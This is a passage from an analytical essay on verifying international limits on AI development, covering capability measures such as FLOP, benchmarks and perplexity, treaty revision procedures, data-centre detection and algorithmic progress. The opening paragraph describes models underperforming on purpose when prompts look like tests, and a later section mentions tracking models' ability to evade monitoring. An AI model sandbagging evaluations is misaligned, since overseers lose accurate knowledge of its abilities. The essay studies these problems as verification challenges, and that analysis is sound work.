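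A test can therefore prove that a model has an ability much more easily than it can prove that the model lacks one. Under a treaty, a developer close to the limit would have an incentive to get a low score. It could give inspectors clumsy prompts, or train the model to do badly when the questions look like a test. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A model could also learn to hold back in tests without anyone intending it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that auditors could briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. This check is sensible, but it requires access to the weights, and if the model still failed the test, a better attempt to bring out the ability might have succeeded.

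Harmful and useful skills also overlap. A model that finds a flaw in a banking program gives the same answer to the bank's engineer and to a thief. A treaty that banned the skill would also take it away from defenders, while one that banned only harmful purposes would apply to the thief but leave the model legal. A chemical company can make a pesticide without keeping nerve agent on site, but a developer cannot easily remove one use of a general skill from a model and leave the others.

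Capability has no natural unit either. *General capability*, a forum post on how to measure AI progress, compares combined benchmark scores with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Ratings like those of chess players are meaningful because each step changes the odds of winning. In the post's example, a one-unit lead gives a 73% chance of beating an opponent and a two-unit lead gives 88%. But those odds apply only to that particular contest. Unlike a rule to halve a 40 kg stock, a rule to halve a model's capability would mean nothing until the parties had agreed on a scale, and the choice of scale would determine what the rule required.

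### Computation and benchmark scores as substitutes

Defining the controlled item by training computation avoids most of these difficulties. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP from the number of weights and tokens, so it knows before starting whether the run is legal. Inspectors can compare the developer's figure with the number of chips and the hours they ran. However, FLOP is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computation then produces a more capable model.

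A threshold for the first large training run can also miss computation that a developer uses later. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers. Caputo saw growing evidence that pre-training was reaching its limits. Events in 2026 have contradicted this, as OpenAI's figures below show, but the legal problem remains because companies now improve models through both pre-training and reasoning. *If Anyone Builds It* addresses part of the problem with a separate limit on post-training, but its definition of training excludes prompting and other methods that leave the weights unchanged.

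Benchmarks measure something closer to the danger than FLOP does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years of the data as over the previous two. The speed-up began around April 2024, when companies started to rely more on reasoning and reinforcement learning. A limit based only on FLOP would not have reflected that change.

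Such a score, though, comes too late and is too imprecise to serve as a legal limit. A developer learns the score after training, when the forbidden model already exists and someone may have copied it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, scored about 154 on the index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty had set the limit at 155, nobody could have said whether Google had broken it. Researchers also write harder questions once the old ones become easy for models, so the scale depends partly on the models it measures. Benchmarks are better suited to helping officials judge when a limit on something else needs revision.

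### Perplexity, and the exchange of November and December 2026

In late 2026, two leading AI companies publicly discussed a third measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use it to compare their models. He argues that nearly all the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of data.

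To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is about 2.15. This means that, on average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss, so a limit on capability would set a minimum permitted loss.

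Pachocki's figures, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted lines to OpenAI's data on models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

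On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the political case for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that people's control of the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for limiting even a well-behaved system, which is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest Pachocki's perplexity as the measure.

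On December 4, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied to Pachocki's post. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

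凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that o3's loss is about the same as GPT-4o's, so reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point difference between their scores.

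The second drawback of Kaplan's measure is that developers can easily manipulate it. A company could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler changes have innocent explanations. If a company divided text into tokens differently, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, an auditor would find it hard to tell whether the company had cheated.

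Third, a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model earns rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

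The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and, as Larsen and colleagues note, had acknowledged that these neglect advances outside pre-training. He also noted that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. The main open question is whether reinforcement learning will keep producing large gains if pre-training stops improving. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough to yield a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems while staying under the limit. They still support the proposal as a start if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name one.

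Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP, because it improves when a developer finds a better pre-training method as well as when the developer buys more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR comment that perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A treaty definition based on perplexity would need a test text that all parties accepted. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, which a foreign inspector could not use. The text would also have to stay secret, because a developer that had seen it could train a model to predict it badly. But without seeing the text, a developer cannot be sure before a training run that the resulting model will be legal.

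### Who may change a definition

Arms-control specialists are familiar with the difficulty of defining a controlled item. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), an essay on what AI researchers can learn from nuclear verification, calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)". It also argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. In 1974, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. American scientists had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded far away, and many early estimates were too high because the rock under the Soviet site carried those waves better than the rock under Nevada. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Yield is a kind of capability, and the two sides eventually agreed on how to measure it.

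Treaties usually keep a definition current by putting the details in an annex that a treaty body can revise, so an AI treaty would not need to get its numbers right the first time. Revision procedures differ in speed and in whether a state must agree before a change binds it.

| Change | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a material to the IAEA's definition | The IAEA's Board of Governors | Under a standard NPT safeguards agreement, only a state that accepts the addition |
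| Changing the CWC's schedules | The council recommends, and the change passes if no party objects within 90 days; otherwise the conference of all parties decides, by two thirds if consensus fails | All parties, normally after 180 days |
| Tightening the timetable for a gas already on the Montreal Protocol's lists | The meeting of the parties; if consensus fails, two thirds, with a majority of both developing and developed countries | All parties, after six months |
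| Adding a new gas to the Montreal Protocol by amendment | The meeting of the parties | Only parties that ratify the amendment |
| Changing the training limit in If Anyone Builds It | The agency's Director-General, at once, if waiting would be a security risk; after 30 days the change needs a majority of the council | All parties, immediately |

The older procedures are slow. The Novichok additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack in England. The delay mattered little because the general clause already banned those agents as weapons. An AI treaty whose broad clause nobody can test would have no such protection while its parties debated a new number. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026. If Anyone Builds It has good reason to call for a procedure that takes days.

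Changing the limit quickly makes the law less certain for those who must follow it. A large training run can take months. If the Director-General lowered the limit halfway through, a run that was legal when it began would apparently have to stop, and the company would lose whatever it had spent. Any regulated industry can tolerate some changes of this kind, but under a treaty that allows military action against violators, an official's emergency order could make a previously lawful project grounds for an attack.

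States would also give up much of their right to consent to new limits. The draft's fifteen-member council can meet with ten members and decide by majority, so six votes could change what every party must forbid. Neither the United States nor China would have a veto. Both the council and the CWC's conference allow 24 hours for a last attempt at consensus, but the conference then requires a two-thirds majority. A party that rejected a new limit could withdraw from the treaty, but it would have to obey the limit during its twelve months' notice.

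Domestic courts may also object. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American courts could not enforce a decision by the parties to the ozone treaty on exemptions for methyl bromide, a fumigant. The court treated the decision as a political commitment rather than law, partly because Congress might not be able to hand its lawmaking power to an international body. A statute that automatically adopted future limits could raise the same constitutional question.

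*If Anyone Builds It* recognises that leaders may be unwilling to give technical experts so much power, and that experts may not trust politicians with technical questions. Alternatively, it suggests, each definition could have its own procedure, depending on how much it matters and how quickly technology might overtake it. It would also suit the paper's aims to distinguish between tightening a limit and loosening it. An emergency reduction that expires after 30 days mostly costs money, while an increase could permit a model that no later vote can recall. The paper has this the wrong way round in one respect, because the council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt a single medical project from the training limit but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone.

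## What inspectors can detect

Much of the evidence inspectors use to detect violations of nuclear, chemical weapons and ozone treaties comes from the substances themselves, which leave particles, residues or gas outside the places where people made or used them. AI training also leaves physical evidence, but this evidence comes from the building and its power supply, and it looks much the same whatever the chips are computing.

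### Particles and residues

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, which a detector can pick up at close range. To find work that a state has not declared, the IAEA also takes swipe samples, a method it introduced in the 1990s. An inspector wipes a small cotton cloth over a wall, a bench or a machine and sends it to a laboratory, where analysts look for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes. Nuclear work scatters such particles widely, and they are very hard to clean up completely. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4%, and a particle from its floor contains 60% uranium-235, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

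A plutonium sample can also show when someone separated it from spent fuel. One isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a steady rate:

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485 × years) − 1

A plutonium sample with 10 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 was separated about two years earlier. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But the IAEA's samples indicated several separations over about three years. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

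Traces of nuclear material can mislead inspectors. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had declared none. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and a comparison with parts from Pakistan later supported this explanation for most of the particles.

Nerve agents break down, but the compounds they leave behind are often equally good evidence. Sarin reacts with water to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which has hardly any other source. This slowly becomes methylphosphonic acid, which can stay in soil for years. In August 1988 aircraft attacked Birjinni, a Kurdish village in northern Iraq. Human rights investigators dug soil from the bomb craters in June 1992, and a British defence laboratory found sarin's breakdown products in it.

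These methods work best when inspectors already know where to look. According to Baker, the IAEA identifies suspect sites using tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information. Nuclear tests are easier to detect from a distance, and about 300 stations around the world monitor for the acoustic waves and airborne particles they produce.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

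Air monitoring has also caught violations of the Montreal Protocol, which has no inspectors of its own. CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, ahead of the final deadline in 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, and winds mix it through the atmosphere, so a few dozen remote stations can track the world total. Scientists work out emissions from a simple balance:

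emissions = amount the atmosphere destroys − measured fall in the amount present

In the years before 2012, the air held about 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11. A molecule lasts about 55 years on average before sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks it up, so about 100,000 tonnes disappeared each year. The stations measured a fall of about 50,000 tonnes a year, which meant leaks were adding the other 50,000.

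In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in air circulation could explain some of this, but they estimated that annual emissions had also risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%. Because leaks from old foam should have been shrinking, the team inferred that someone was making CFC-11 again without reporting it. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

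Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published an undercover investigation in which 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 in foam, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the location using measurements from stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there jump when the wind blows from a polluting region, and a weather model can trace the air back to its source. Emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the source of the rest, partly because many industrial regions had no station near enough.

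China inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. According to two papers in *Nature* in 2021, global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level.

Monitoring stations did detect the rise in CFC-11 emissions, but more than five years passed between its start and the first paper. The stations also measure only what escapes into the air, and most CFC-11 stays in foam for decades. One of the 2021 papers could only estimate that the hidden production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock that had yet to leak. Damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly enough for governments to act on evidence this late and imprecise. A secret training run may last a few months, and it produces no emissions that scientists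 could distinguish from those of any other electricity use.

### Files, chips and buildings

A file of model weights leaves no physical trace that reveals what the model can do. If the owner encrypts the file, its contents look like random numbers, and an inspector cannot distinguish it from an encrypted film archive of the same size.

A chip is an object that has to be kept somewhere, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that AI chips are not particularly distinct physically. A chip that is powered off gives off no heat or unusual radiation, and in a crate it could pass for other electronics. An expert can identify it by opening the server, but has to find the server first. A running H100, by contrast, turns up to 700 watts of electricity into heat, about as much as a small electric heater.

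Tens of thousands of such chips in one building are much easier to notice. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, large sites are discoverable because of the cooling equipment needed to keep billions of dollars' worth of hardware from overheating. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from satellite images, building permits and hardware specifications. Power plants also leave records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start powering Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis.

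None of this shows what the chips are doing, and power is only a rough guide to how many there are. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and draws 946 megawatts (MW). A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses draws 1,037 MW but has only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 gets almost 50% more computing from each megawatt, so an analyst who estimated capacity from power alone could be wrong by about that much.

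Heat can show whether a site is running. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu says the image reveals activity there in near real time. The data centre belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, but a hall full of AI chips would also look hot, so heat alone does not distinguish the two. Epoch AI's researchers, according to 404 Media, accept that even a perfect analysis of a building might not show who uses it or how much.

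### How small a site can outsiders find?

In the notes to If Anyone Builds It, MIRI's researchers give rough estimates of how hard computing sites of different sizes are to detect. Sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and the press reports on many of them. Intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. The researchers are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They do not show how they arrived at these figures.

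Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar result in *How to Catch a GPU*. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and might occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

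| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If Anyone Builds It | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to find | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably traceable | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 or fewer | 0.1 MW or less | Difficult | Nothing distinctive outside |

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller sites. An intelligence agency with better images and informants may do much better.

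A determined government would also try to hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Additional Research for Plan A*, by a team that models secret AI projects, reports that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain. Public searches provide little evidence about hidden sites, because Epoch AI's researchers find sites partly through news reports, according to its *Methodology*, and a secret project would try to stay out of the news. The sites in Epoch's catalogue hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although Epoch looks only for large sites.

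False alarms make small sites even harder to detect. If a program checked images of a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 innocent buildings. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires parties to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a limit about 600 times lower than the size its drafters think intelligence services can probably trace. To find clusters between those two sizes, it relies on domestic authorities with sales records and police powers, as well as whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

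As chips improve, a given amount of computing will be harder to detect from its power use and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt increases about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for three years, a 10 MW building that now holds 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 41,000 (10,000 × 1.6³) with no more power or cooling.

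### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the limits of seismology held up negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some doubtful tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The Americans had once wanted twenty, and had lowered that number partly because seismology had improved.

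A made-up example shows why the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose there are 70 doubtful tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 20% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 42% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven inspections would not guarantee finding a test. A government could accept three inspections if it thought a 20% risk of exposure would deter Moscow. Otherwise, it might reject even seven.

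Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Disagreements about procedures and wording were also obstacles. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the treaty as a precedent for fitting the rules to what inspectors can find, and suggests that parties could declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. The drafters admit that this would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

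Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how politicians can exploit this kind of doubt. Scientists knew that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion, but not how practical it would be. Opponents of a test ban used the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret AI training run monitors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability.

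### Assurance and secrecy

More access would reduce the doubt, but it could also make the inspected state less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though they could save a great deal of money by doing so. A state must let its rival see enough to be sure that it is complying, but not so much that the rival learns how to attack it. A deal is possible only if one side can be reassured with no more access than the other can safely give. Otherwise, both may want an agreement and still be unable to make one.

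One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the sites that UN inspectors searched for banned weapons also belonged to the forces protecting Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi security and weapons sites, and the next month American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Iraq's fear of spying had some basis, although it also had many other reasons for obstructing inspectors, as it had done for years.

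How much inspection conflicts with secrecy depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large and immobile and has no civilian use, so a satellite can photograph it without exposing commercial secrets. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and an inspector has to examine commercial processes inside the plant to find out which. Large AI data centres resemble silos in one way and fermenters in another. Analysts can find them from above, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a forbidden training run. Checking what the chips are doing requires much closer access.

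Daley imagines a treaty between the United States and China under which both declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips the operator used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what passed over the network. From the answers, the monitor could also learn how fast the other country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do secret work. Better analysis software would help the monitor catch cheating but also extract more secrets, including from records stored years earlier.

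This leads to what Daley calls a feedback loop. Fear of spying makes governments restrict access, and the remaining doubt gives domestic opponents a reason to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear. The argument is plausible, but it comes from nuclear history, and nobody has yet tried to negotiate such access to data centres. Baker is more optimistic. He notes that nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear power facilities were, and that Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. However, locations are less sensitive than training methods, and Baker's optimism depends on someone first developing ways to inspect chips without exposing data.

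At industrial plants, chemical inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals that match the OPCW's reference library, so the company's other compounds stay secret. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability", and wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Filtering works for chemicals because inspectors know in advance which molecules they are looking for. No comparable library exists for training runs, and Daley concedes that nobody knows whether such filtering could withstand a hostile government.

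Daley proposes a bargain that gives each country early warning of the other's large training runs, which is worth having only if both expect a long competition. Even with good filtering, a country that believed a short lead in AI would give it lasting dominance would have little reason to admit monitors. For countries that do want warning, Daley recommends testing the equipment together before their negotiating positions are fixed, as an international group of seismologists and other scientists did for two decades before the comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996. AI developers will not wait two decades, so Daley suggests short rounds of unofficial trials to measure what each monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning.

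## How better algorithms weaken compute limits

Even perfect monitoring would enforce only the limit written in the treaty. That limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in Miotti's text and in MIRI's drafts, and it allows more capable models each year as training methods improve.

### Effective compute

Researchers describe this effect with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × efficiency factor

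Physical FLOP are the operations the chips carry out. The efficiency factor compares today's methods with those of a chosen starting year. If a company in 2028 uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP with 2025 methods, the factor is 10 and the run's effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every h months. The efficiency factor then doubles every h months, and after t months a fixed cap is worth:

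10²⁴ × 2^(t/h)

If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every 16 months, then after three years a developer who obeys a treaty's unchanged cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can build a model that would originally have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure rises to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the halving time is 8 months, and 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it is 4 months.

*If Anyone Builds It* sets the cap below the level at which it considers models dangerous, partly to leave "a buffer against algorithmic progress". How long the buffer lasts depends on where the danger begins, which nobody knows. If it begins at 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2025, the buffer is a factor of 100, or 6.6 halvings. That is almost nine years if h is 16 months, but only 27 months if h is 4 months.

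Nuclear technology has improved too. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity older gaseous diffusion plants needed, so a state can now hide an enrichment plant in a much smaller building. But centrifuges have not changed what the plant has to produce. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must still weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, as it did in 1945, because that mass depends on how the nuclei absorb and release neutrons.

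Weapon designers can use less plutonium by compressing it or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the IAEA should therefore cut its significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg. If they were right, the IAEA's figure is too high by a factor of eight after decades of weapons research. If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every 8 months, a fixed compute cap would be too high by the same factor after only two years, and the error would keep doubling.

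### How researchers measure the rate

The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a formula to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts. It predicts a model's loss from its number of weights, its number of training tokens and its year. The year accounts for later models reaching a lower loss with the same number of weights and tokens. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 147 if it halved every 5 months, and by a factor of 6 if it halved every 14 months.

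Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025). The earlier estimate implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small modern models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other papers that the remaining ones added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

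Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. LSTMs, which most language models were until about 2017, read a text one token after another. The Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. When the team trained both at several sizes, the Transformer's loss fell faster as computation increased, so its advantage grew from modest in small runs to very large in big ones. Including this effect, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the scale of the largest models.

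Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress if it gives the same capability for less computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44 times.

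| Estimate | Gain in efficiency | Halving time | Multiplier on a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 22,000 in 11 years | 8 months (5 to 14) | 23 (6 to 147) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 6,930 in 11 years | about 10 months | 11 |
| Patel and Han, small models | about 44 in 6 years | about 13 months | 7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under 100 in 11 years | over 20 months | under 3.5 |

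The halving times in the last three rows are calculated from the total gains, assuming a steady rate. That assumption is doubtful for the Gundlach figures because one design change accounts for most of the gain at large scale. The studies cover only pre-training, so they leave out gains from post-training and inference.

### Does a cap slow its own erosion?

If new methods help large runs most, a treaty that keeps runs small also reduces the benefit from those methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), part of a debate about whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold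 gain. But part of that gain exists only because the run was bigger. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with the old 10²⁵ FLOP, the result might match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

The difference compounds. Over three years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain multiplies the effective compute allowed under a cap by 37, and a 2.5-fold gain multiplies it by 16. Davidson thinks the distortion in companies' real figures is probably minor because they measure progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

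However, a treaty would push the largest legal run far below what leading companies use now, rather than just hold computation constant, so the correction should be larger than in Davidson's example. The same essay supposes that mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token, multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computation, the method would multiply efficiency by about 3.1 at the treaty's cap and about 1.8 at 10²² FLOP.

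The cap therefore slows the algorithmic progress that weakens it, but mainly for training runs well below the cap. DeepSeek-V3, which used only three times the computation the cap allows, is itself a mixture-of-experts model. The slow rate in the last row of the table comes from experiments thousands of times smaller. It is more relevant to someone training in secret on a few chips than to a company working just under the legal limit.

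### What the 2026 figures measure

Much more evidence about the pace of AI progress has appeared since November 2026, but none of it measures the halving time directly. The most striking evidence is the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, but Cotra and Denain plotted the loss against release date, not computation. A later model may have a lower loss because OpenAI used better methods, more chips for longer, or both. Nobody can calculate how much computation the new methods saved without knowing how much each model used.

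Even a precise measurement of a model's loss leaves the computation saved by better methods very uncertain, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. In a typical scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to computation to the power −0.05. If training could in principle remove all of the loss, lowering it from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 5 times as much computation with unchanged methods, methods 5 times as efficient with unchanged computation, or some mixture of the two. If no method could push the loss below 0.5, the factor would be 190 instead of 5.

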